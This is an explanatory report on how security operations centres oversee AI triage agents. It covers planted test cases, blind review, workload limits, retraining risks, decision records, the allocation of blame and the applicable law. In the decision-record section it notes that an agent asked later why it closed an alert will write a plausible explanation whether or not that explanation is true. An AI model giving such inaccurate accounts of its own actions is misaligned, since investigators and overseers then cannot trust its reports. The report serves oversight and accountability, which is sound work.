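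When the analyst and the agent reach the same answer, the analyst should not treat the agreement as two independent pieces of evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight but also treated those predictions as independent of what they already knew. In the clerk's case, both the analyst and the agent may have relied on the same incomplete sign-in log.

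The main drawback is time, because the analyst has to do much of the work that the agent was supposed to save. At five minutes per first judgement, 100 alerts would take more than eight hours. A centre could reserve commit-first review for the alert types where a miss would do the most harm, plus a random sample of the others. It could also save time by showing the analyst the agent's records and list of searches without its verdict.

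### Planted cases at airports and in the laboratory

Airport screeners also rarely see real threats, so many countries require threat image projection, a system that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test, and the system records the result. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must take remedial training and pass a test before returning to work.

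*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the fake threats planted in X-ray images. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. Detection rates for real threats may be lower, because some of the planted ones look fake. When 51 screeners examined 600 of the images, they rated 34% as showing a visible fault or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They gave this rating to 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but to 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

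Planted cases can improve detection of other targets as well as measure performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding planted targets with feedback raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that students looked earlier at shapes resembling the most often planted targets, but didn't inspect more of the screen. In another experiment, when every planted target was of one type, detection of the other type didn't improve.

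Chen and Howe had less success with planted cases in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). They simulated breast screening and compared planting with the practice in Victoria, Australia, where two radiologists read each scan independently. They found no convincing evidence that planting made people better at telling targets from harmless shapes. In their more realistic experiment, with planting, people reported more targets but also raised more false alarms. In the other experiment, with planting, people took 22.8 seconds to decide that nothing was there, compared with 13.5 under double reading.

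Planted cases could be useful in a SOC even if they only made analysts more suspicious. In the phishing trial, analysts who saw "benign" verdicts became much less willing to call an email malicious, and planted cases might reverse some of that shift. The extra false alarms would be acceptable wherever a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm.

### Planting cases in a SOC

A SOC would have to plant fewer cases than the experimenters did. Becker and colleagues' first experiment planted 50 targets among 250 ordinary trials, so a quarter of all trials contained a target. Chen and Howe raised the share from 4% to 44%. In a centre that reviews 100 alerts a day, planting one case a day would raise the apparent base rate only to about 1%, the level at which Sawyer and Hancock's participants did worst. Planting five a day would raise it to about 5% and take 50 minutes of analysts' time,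 at ten minutes per case.

With five analysts on duty each day, that averages one case per analyst per shift. The number should vary at random, because an analyst who knew there was exactly one would relax after finding it.

Each case should contain an AI mistake, to test whether the reviewer catches it. Staff who test the organisation's defences could sign in to a spare finance mailbox from abroad and create a forwarding rule, which would leave real log entries for the analyst to find. The screen would then show a wrong "benign" verdict. The best source of wrong verdicts is the agent's own errors in earlier tests, because they come with its actual reasoning. The cases should cover many kinds of attack and agent error, because students in the letter search improved only on what researchers had planted. Some cases should show harmless activity with a "malicious" verdict, so that analysts can't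 do well by rejecting everything the agent closes.

A planted attack counts as caught if the analyst escalates it or calls it malicious. An analyst would see about 20 planted cases over 20 shifts. If all were attacks and the analyst caught 16, the detection rate would be 80%, with a plausible range of 58% to 92%. This range is too wide for a fair monthly pass mark. If five analysts together caught 80 of 100 planted attacks, the range would be 71% to 87%, narrow enough to reveal a serious decline. The team should also track false alarms, because an analyst who escalates every case will catch every planted attack.

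Analysts should know that the programme exists but not which cases belong to it. A SOC also needs protection because its staff can lock accounts and disconnect machines within seconds, a problem that airport screeners rarely face.

| Risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| An analyst disrupts a working system | Use only spare accounts and machines, and have the response software simulate any action against them |
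| An analyst wakes the head of finance about a test | Reveal the test when the analyst tries to contact anyone outside the team |
| An analyst dismisses a real attack as a test | Require analysts to treat every case as real until the software reveals it |
| A real intruder uses a spare account | Give the on-call manager the test schedule, and treat any unscheduled activity as real |
| A real incident needs everyone's attention | Let the manager withdraw all planted cases at once |
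| Tests distort statistics or the agent's training | Tag them in a field that analysts can't see, and exclude them from both |

Analysts may learn to recognise the spare accounts, as screeners recognise badly placed guns. Changing the accounts regularly would help, as would asking analysts after each test whether they had guessed it was a test.

### Warnings and the "AI" label

Telling reviewers that the AI makes mistakes takes almost no effort, but the effect depends on how they already see the AI. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) studied this in school grading, not in security. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw one student's exercise, a list showing which of five answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong, because the work deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that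 the mark came from either a colleague or an AI, then asked for the teacher's own mark.

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were further from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from an AI rather than a colleague. The average gap was 1.6 points with the AI label and 1.4 with the colleague label. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the AI label widened the gap by an estimated 0.3 points, or 22%, compared with about 14% in the unadjusted averages. The label made no significant difference when the suggested mark was too generous.

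Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology seemed to defer most to the harsh AI mark, though comparisons between these groups are uncertain. The researchers think people took strictness as a sign of competence. They asked teachers about the grader's ability only after the teachers had chosen a mark, so the evidence for this explanation is suggestive, not conclusive.

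A centre can't use the direction of the teachers' deference to predict whether its analysts will defer more to an AI's "malicious" verdicts, the harsh ones in security, or to its "benign" ones. The clear effect in the phishing trial was on "benign" verdicts. The teachers also all had a suggested mark, and only its supposed source varied.

Goulas and colleagues didn't test a remedy. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), Megalokonomou argues that people need to see specifically how and when their judgement is likely to fail, and says her team is developing a training course for teachers. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* provides some support for simpler warnings. In that experiment, 93% of participants who received information about AI errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of those who didn't. A SOC should give such a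 warning but not rely on it, because noticing some errors is much easier than catching the one that matters.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking default judgments, which courts issue when one side doesn't respond to a case. Reviewers caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its wrong advice. The assistant made a separate recommendation on each legal requirement, which may have made its errors easier to find than errors in a single overall verdict.

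### A blind second review

In a blind second review, another analyst investigates a sample of cases without seeing the AI's verdict or the first analyst's. A third person settles any disagreement. Unlike an audit of alerts that the agent closed alone, a blind review also tests human reviewers' decisions.

Breast screening in Victoria uses this arrangement for every scan, but the evidence that it keeps reviewers from missing rare targets is mixed. Chen and Howe cite research in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first. Becker and colleagues cite one study that found a benefit and another that didn't. Two analysts at the same centre may also share training and assumptions that lead them to the same errors. The second analyst should therefore run new searches and preferably have a different background from the first.

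Comparing the two sets of answers also gives an estimate of how many errors both analysts missed. Suppose that over six months the first analyst caught 12 of the AI's errors in the sample and the second caught 10, including eight of the first analyst's 12, or two-thirds. If the second analyst also caught two-thirds of all the errors in the sample, there were 15 in total. Together the two found 14, so they probably both missed at least one. This assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, so if they tend to miss the same errors, the true number is higher.

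Reviewing five cases a day at ten minutes each would take about 50 minutes, plus time to settle disagreements. A centre with two analysts might have to exchange cases with another organisation. That would raise confidentiality questions, and the second reviewer would lack local knowledge.

### Practice without AI

Regular practice could maintain analysts' skills and show whether they are fading. Each analyst might spend an hour or two a week (at most 5% of a 40-hour week) investigating old or simulated cases without the agent, then seeing the right answers. If the centre gives analysts a comparable set of cases every few months, falling scores would be evidence of skill loss.

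Practice cases should include far more attacks than the live queue does. Layman and Roden cite an experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012) in which one group trained on simulated alerts that were 52% attacks and another on a set that was 12% attacks. Both groups then judged alerts that were 32% attacks. The group trained on more attacks caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. Layman and Roden also cite Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015), who found that knowing the particular network improved decisions more than general expertise did. The centre's own past cases are therefore probably the best training material.

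A centre without such cases could start with the dataset from *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020), which describes a platform for experiments on alert triage. The dataset has 73 labelled "impossible traveller" alerts, 30 of them real attacks, which is enough for a few sessions on one type of alert.

### Workload limits

A limit on how many cases an analyst reviews in a shift should depend on what is in the queue. Participants in Layman and Roden's experiment took 40% longer when most alerts were false. At that rate, an analyst who could finish 100 alerts from a queue with fewer false ones would finish about 70 in the same time if most were false. A quota based on the faster queue would push the analyst to skip checks in the slower one.

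Chen and Howe cite research in which forcing people to search longer didn't reduce misses in difficult tasks. A centre can find a suitable limit on the number of reviews by placing planted cases at random points in the shift and comparing detection after 10, 20 and 30 reviews. A sharp fall after the twentieth review would be a better basis for the limit than a round number from a vendor.

The centre also has to decide what happens to alerts above the limit. If the agent closes them automatically, the limit still protects analysts from fatigue, but nobody reviews those alerts. Leaving them open in a visible backlog is safer and gives managers a reason to hire someone or fix a noisy detection rule.

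### Feeding corrections back to the AI

When an analyst corrects an agent's verdict, engineers can use the correction to retrain the model or adjust its instructions, and some products turn corrections into lessons for later cases. But this improves the agent only if the corrections are right.

The error rates in the phishing trial suggest that only about a tenth of analysts' corrections of the agent's benign verdicts would be right. For every 1,000 reported emails, analysts would also approve about 11 missed attacks, which would enter the training data as confirmed harmless emails. An agent trained on these answers could learn to raise more false alarms and become more confident that the attacks it misses are harmless.

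The agent's answers also influence the analysts' answers. If analysts adopt the agent's bias and then supply the data to retrain it, each round of retraining could reinforce the original mistake, while their rising agreement with the agent would look like improvement.

A centre can reduce this risk by training the agent only on verdicts that someone has confirmed with outside evidence, such as a phone call to the clerk, or that a blind second reviewer also reached. Before adopting any update, engineers should test the updated agent on recorded attacks kept out of its training, and reject the update if it misses more of them than the current version does.

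Facts about the organisation should be treated differently from verdicts. "The clerk is working in Spain until 31 August" is useful to the agent and easy to check, and it should expire on that date. "Foreign sign-ins by this clerk are harmless" is a conclusion drawn from that fact. An agent that stored this conclusion permanently would ignore an attacker who used her stolen password from abroad in September.

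## Who answers for a decision

Suppose the agent ignores an attacker who signs in with the clerk's password, and the forwarded invoices help a criminal divert a $15,000 payment. When managers ask who was responsible, an engineer might name the AI vendor, the vendor might name the analyst on duty, and a regulator might name the board. All three could be right, because "responsible" has several meanings.

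### Four kinds of responsibility

Performing a task means doing the work, such as searching the sign-in log or disabling an account. Approving it means letting it go ahead when you have the power to stop it. People are answerable for a result if others can demand an explanation and expect them to fix what went wrong. A person or company is legally liable if a court or regulator can make them pay compensation or a fine. An AI agent can perform tasks, but it has no money or position to lose, so people and companies remain answerable and liable for what it does.

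A company runs its own SOC by day and buys night cover from an outside provider. The AI agent may close any alert it judges benign, but the provider's analyst must approve before it disables an account. The table compares two mistakes. In the first, the agent closes an alert about a hijacked mailbox. In the second, an alert flags a forwarding rule that a clerk set up herself while on holiday. The analyst approves locking her account without calling her, and the company misses a payment run the next morning.

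| | AI wrongly closes the alert | AI wrongly disables the account |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Neither performed nor approved the closure; answerable only if assigned to audit closed alerts | Approved the lock; answerable for the checks they had the means to make |
| SOC manager | Answerable for testing the agent and auditing its closures | Answerable for the phone procedure, and for checking that the provider follows it |
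| Security chief | Approved the rule that lets the agent close alerts; answerable to the board for it | Approved the rule for locking accounts; answerable for agreeing exceptions with the head of finance |
| Board | Answerable to owners and regulators for the risk the company accepted; the company bears the loss unless it can recover it | Answerable for the same policy; the company may be liable to suppliers it paid late |
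| Outside provider | Possibly liable to the company if its contract included checking closures | Answerable for its analyst's training and workload; possibly liable if the approval broke the agreed procedure |
| AI vendor | Supplied the agent that performed the closure; answerable for faults it knew about; liability depends on contract and product law | Supplied the agent that proposed and performed the lock; otherwise the same |

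When an agent wrongly closes an alert under a standing rule, nobody has approved that particular closure. The security chief approved the rule months earlier, and the agent has since applied it to thousands of alerts. Investigators who looked only for the person who clicked would find nobody in this case, and would find the night analyst if an analyst had to approve each closure, although the same executives chose both arrangements.

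The entries on liability are the least certain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation that uses an agent and the person who reviews its work. Contracts will settle many disputes, often in the vendor's favour. *Humans Outside the Loop* describes how contracts limit the liability of companies that create AI products for the harm those products cause.

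The analyst's presence may protect the vendor from liability. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* describes American doctrines under which a skilled professional between a product and its end user can shield the manufacturer from liability. The article's examples are medical, and it is unclear whether a court would treat an analyst with a few seconds per case as that kind of professional.

In TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, a Splunk executive says that boards and regulators will expect an explanation from the organisation, and usually from its security chief. This is probably accurate, but it also suits Splunk, which sells security software.

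Some writers want the law to place more of the liability on whoever designs or configures the system. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) favours strict liability, under which an injured party doesn't have to prove carelessness, so that a firm can't use its agent's apparent reasoning as an excuse. Strict liability would give the people who set the agent's thresholds a reason to set them carefully. It could also make a company pay for attacks that no reasonable review would have caught, such as the four that Yang and colleagues found could not be detected from network alerts.

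### When it is fair to blame the reviewer

The night analyst did approve the wrong lock. Whether the company can fairly blame them depends on the conditions in which they worked.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues propose four conditions for oversight that reduces risk in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). The overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, have control over their own actions, and intend to do the job properly. The researchers argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, whatever their intentions. In a SOC, these conditions mean that the reviewer needs information, time, competence and the authority to refuse.

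The analyst had enough information if the screen showed the foreign sign-in, the searches and the clerk's phone number. If it showed only "account takeover, 95% confident", they had little to check. The analyst also needs to be competent, and a new recruit may not know that a search can come back empty because the account name was wrong. A manager who assigns that recruit to work a night shift alone is responsible for that choice.

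*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a reviewer who handles 300 proposals a day, which allows 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. The fastest of the Companion's three main users at the university SOC took a median of 7.6 minutes per ticket. At that pace, 300 tickets would take 38 hours. Whoever set that workload would be more to blame than the reviewer who rushed.

Having enough time doesn't guarantee attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. An article in JOLT Digest describes the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which pilots used to a reliable autothrottle failed to monitor their instruments for several minutes after the autothrottle malfunctioned. An analyst who comes across one missed attack in 310 shifts is in a similar position.

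The analyst needs real authority to refuse, and Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A Reject button is close to a pseudo-option if managers reprimand anyone who uses it, or if rejecting the lock leaves the forwarding rule running and the analyst has no other way to stop it.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of options affects people's sense of their own responsibility. Online, 274 participants watched ten videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In each, the drone got into trouble, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. The screen always listed six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last video, every action led to a crash.

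Participants with only one available action chose correctly more often, because in the earlier videos the one action the AI left them was the right one. They also felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups did. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference. Participants could always reject everything, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting couldn't save the drone.

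The participants had little experience of drones and nothing real at stake, and their feeling less responsible doesn't show that they were. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer needs at least one workable alternative to the AI's proposal. For the clerk's mailbox, this could be a button that blocks outside forwarding but leaves the account open. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could add a second option just to make a reviewer feel responsible.

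An analyst should answer for not ringing the clerk if they had a dozen cases that night, a full list of searches, her number on the screen and a rule that says to ring her. They still shouldn't answer for the missed payment run if nobody had told them about it.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who unfairly takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, blaming the nearest operator protects the reputation of the technology.

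One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored earlier trouble with the clogged filters that set off the accident. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a headline.

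In the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. News reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

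Elish acknowledges that the operators in both cases made serious mistakes, but she objects to treating those mistakes as the whole cause. Two well-known accidents can't show how often people make that error, and she gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became widely known. She limits her argument to how the public assigns blame and doesn't analyse legal liability.

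The Therac-25 case suggests that a slow investigation can protect operators from blame, and investigations of security breaches often take months. But a company can check its SOC's approval log and find out within minutes which analyst approved the agent's verdict. Under pressure to explain the breach, it could announce that an analyst had approved the verdict and leave out how many verdicts that analyst had to approve.

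### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, mostly laws and official guidance. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some insisted on human discretion, and some required "meaningful" oversight. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies ask. They defer to wrong advice, override correct advice, and often do no better with explanations or training.

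Green then argues that such policies do harm because they make a faulty system look safe and shift blame down to its operators. A vendor can promote an algorithm as better than people, then blame the person checking it when it fails. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief, who chose to use the system, and the vendors, who chose to sell it, were more responsible than the detective.

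Sterz and colleagues offer a partial reply. They accept that the evidence is mixed, but cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors and designs that helped operators do so. In one design, the machine decides alone when only one answer is plausible, and otherwise a person chooses from a short list. On some tasks, this made the joint decisions more accurate.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue for regulating the whole arrangement of person and machine. They note that the person may have many different roles. If the night analyst is there to contribute local knowledge, a company that gives them no way to reach the clerk has defeated that purpose. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and that the law should assign responsibility with this in mind.

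The phishing trial supports parts of both positions, since analysts who saw the AI's verdicts caught only about half of the attacks it had been set up to miss. Green himself calls it an open question how far better design could improve oversight. He also argues that even perfect oversight would legitimize unjust systems, such as police surveillance of a whole city. That argument is weaker against a tool that looks for stolen passwords, though it might apply if the tool began to profile employees.

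His remedy would work well in a SOC. He would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using the algorithm. A company has no equivalent of public approval, but its board could refuse to count human review as a safeguard until the SOC has measured how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

### The decision record

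To assign blame fairly after a mistake, an investigator has to know what information the agent and the analyst each had. The decision record stores what they saw, concluded and did. The table lists the record's fields and a fault that each could reveal in the clerk's case.

| Field | What to store | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The complete alert, and the rule that decided who would handle it | The alert type was on the automatic-closure list by mistake |
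| Model and instruction version | The exact model, instructions, stored lessons and permissions | A stored lesson treated all her foreign sign-ins as harmless |
| Queries and raw results | Every search as the software ran it, including empty and failed ones | The agent searched for her full name and found nothing |
| Verdict | The agent's original verdict and report, before anyone edited them | The agent found the foreign sign-in but gave it little weight |
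| What was displayed | A snapshot of the screen, and which details the analyst opened | The screen hid the search list behind a link |
| Time spent | When the analyst opened and closed the case, and how many others were waiting | The analyst approved in four seconds, with 80 cases waiting |
| Analyst's change and reason | The analyst's name, first and final answers, and evidence for the final one | The analyst first chose "malicious", then switched to agree with the agent |
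| Action | What the agent proposed, who approved it, and what the software did to which account | The software also locked a colleague's account |
| Reversal | Who undid the action, when and why, and whether everything worked again | Nobody had saved the forwarding rule before deleting it |

Ordinary software should record these fields as events happen. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* warns against relying on an agent's own explanation, which it calls a "post-hoc mirage", and would accept only records made at the time by the surrounding systems. If an agent is asked on Monday why it closed an alert on Saturday, it will write a plausible answer whether or not that answer describes what happened. Rerunning the case can't replace the records, because a language model can give a different answer the second time and the vendor may have withdrawn the version that made the decision.

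Suppose an analyst reviewed the alert on the hijacked mailbox and agreed with the agent's "benign" verdict. The investigator would start with the raw sign-in log. If the 02:40 sign-in is missing, the logging failed, and neither the agent nor the analyst could have found it. If the sign-in is in the log but not in the agent's results, the saved queries should show why. If the agent retrieved the sign-in and still chose "benign", the agent weighed the evidence badly.

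The next step is to find out why the analyst agreed. The snapshot shows whether the sign-in was on the screen. If it was, the time field shows whether the analyst had a reasonable chance to consider it. A four-second review suggests a staffing problem if 80 cases were waiting, but if the queue was empty, the analyst needs to explain why the review was so short. Who is responsible depends on the finding, and could be the engineer who maintains the logs, the vendor, the screen's designer, the manager or the analyst.

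The record can't show whether anyone was reading an open window, and it may miss checks the analyst made on another system. It won't include a phone call to the clerk unless the analyst notes it. The record also needs protection, because an intruder could try to alter it and it contains details of employees' movements. The agent's own account shouldn't be able to edit it, and few people should have permission to read it.

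### Target, 2013

The 2013 breach of the American retailer Target predates these agents, but it shows what a record and a clear owner might change. Late that year, criminals stole about 40 million payment-card numbers from Target, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff reconstructed the attack in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). They relied on press reports and outside analyses, before Target had finished its own forensic work, so some details may be wrong.

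The attackers got into Target's network on 12 November with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By 30 November they had infected most of the company's payment terminals.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 28 November | Symantec antivirus software detects malicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | Attackers install software for sending out the stolen data; the FireEye detection system raises an urgent alert |
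| 2–3 December | They install updated versions, which trigger more alerts, and data begins to leave the network |
| 12 December | The US Department of Justice contacts Target |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malicious software |

FireEye could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team hadn't allowed it to. Target's staff didn't act on the alerts either. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff thought analysts might have taken it for a false alarm if the system often raised them.

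*Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) reports that two experts told Reuters the vast majority of FireEye's customers also switched off automatic deletion, because the product's mistakes could halt email and web traffic. It also reports that staff at another retailer, Neiman Marcus, ignored almost 60,000 alarms during a breach.

Switching off an automatic response can be sensible, but the company then needs someone to do the work. Target might have stopped the theft if a named person, with a deputy, had been responsible for answering FireEye alerts by a deadline. The first of those alerts came about two days before data began to leave, so even a reply on the next working day might have been soon enough.

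A decision record only stores what people do, so it wouldn't have stopped anything that week. But it would have shown investigators who saw the alerts, what else was in the queue, and whether someone judged the alerts harmless or nobody opened them. Target needed better evidence on the screen or better training if someone dismissed the alerts, and more staff or fewer alerts if nobody opened them.

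Neither measure would have fixed the contractor's weak security or the poor separation between the contractor's access and the payment terminals. A named owner facing thousands of false alarms a day might also have missed the alert, and would then have been an obvious person to blame. Target had passed an assessment against the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013, two months before the attack, which shows that passing an assessment doesn't guarantee protection.

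### When the record watches the analyst

A record detailed enough to protect an analyst from unfair blame also lets a manager monitor every minute of the analyst's shift. This may change how analysts work, sometimes for the worse.

If the software asks for a reason only when an analyst disagrees with the agent, agreeing is quicker and draws less attention. If managers question short reviews, analysts may leave cases open while they do something else. Analysts who fear blame for a missed attack may escalate everything. Green describes official guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the machine too often. A manager could turn this into a quota for disagreement, which would make little sense in a queue where the agent is nearly always right.

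A centre can reduce these effects by asking analysts for a brief reason for every disagreement and some agreements. It can look at review times for the whole team, and open one person's record only after an incident or repeated failures on planted cases. Analysts should be able to read and comment on their own records, and should be told in writing who else can read them and why. Analysts have a reason to keep the record accurate if they expect it to show that their workload is impossible.

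### Binding law and official advice

Several laws assign some of these responsibilities. In the EU, the AI Act regulates AI systems by risk level, NIS2 covers cybersecurity in important sectors, DORA covers technology risk in finance, and the GDPR protects personal data. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to disclose serious incidents. Everything in the table is binding on the organisations named.

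| Law | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk AI | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk AI | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; keep the logs they control for at least six months |
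| NIS2, Articles 20 and 23 | Many medium and large organisations in listed sectors, through national law | Management must approve and oversee security measures and can be liable for failures; the organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notice within 72 |
| DORA, Articles 5 and 28 | Financial firms | Management bears ultimate responsibility for technology risk; the firm stays fully responsible when it uses an outside provider |
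| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that handle personal data | Restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person |
| SEC incident rule (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | Public companies that file with the SEC | Disclose a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and make that decision without unreasonable delay |

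The AI Act's oversight duties probably don't apply to an ordinary triage agent, because it probably isn't high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but under recital 55, components used solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amends the Act, also narrows the meaning of "safety component". Under its recitals, a system qualifies only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems meant only for automation or efficiency don't qualify.

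Other uses could be high-risk, such as an agent that also controls safety equipment in a power station, or software that monitors and evaluates employees' performance, which the Act lists under employment. The high-risk rules could therefore cover a program that scores analysts from their decision records, even if the centre's triage agent is not high-risk. Article 26 would then require the employer to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using the scoring program.

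The amendment to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delays the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives both new dates. The amendment also softens a duty that applies at every risk level. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now must take measures to support that understanding.

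Even where Article 26 of the AI Act isn't binding, it is a useful checklist for judging whether it is fair to blame the overseer. It covers competence and authority, but it covers time only if "support" is read to include it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* stresses that appointing an overseer under the Act doesn't transfer the organisation's accountability under the GDPR to that person.

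NIS2 and DORA place responsibility on management, so a board can't avoid it by blaming the night analyst or the outside provider. Neither addresses an attack that an AI agent recorded and then closed as benign, and companies may dispute when they "became aware" of it. A decision record would at least show when a person first saw the evidence. The SEC's reporting deadline runs from when a company decides that an incident is material, and a single $15,000 fraud would rarely be material to a public company. Under a separate 2022 US law, CISA must require critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but the reporting duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect.

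Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, which can include security verdicts about employees. Locking the clerk's mailbox until morning probably isn't a significant enough effect, but dismissing her on an agent's verdict that she had leaked invoices almost certainly would be. Green points out that, on a literal reading, any nominal human involvement avoids the restriction, which gives employers a reason to have someone approve decisions without really reviewing them. European regulators call for more than a token review in their guidance. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025.

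The latest guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, is advisory and still a draft. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The underlying framework is voluntary, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST publishes preliminary draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the draft used "AI". NIST held three working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026 and lists it as still under review. A company could make parts of the draft binding on itself and its night-cover provider by writing them into their contract.
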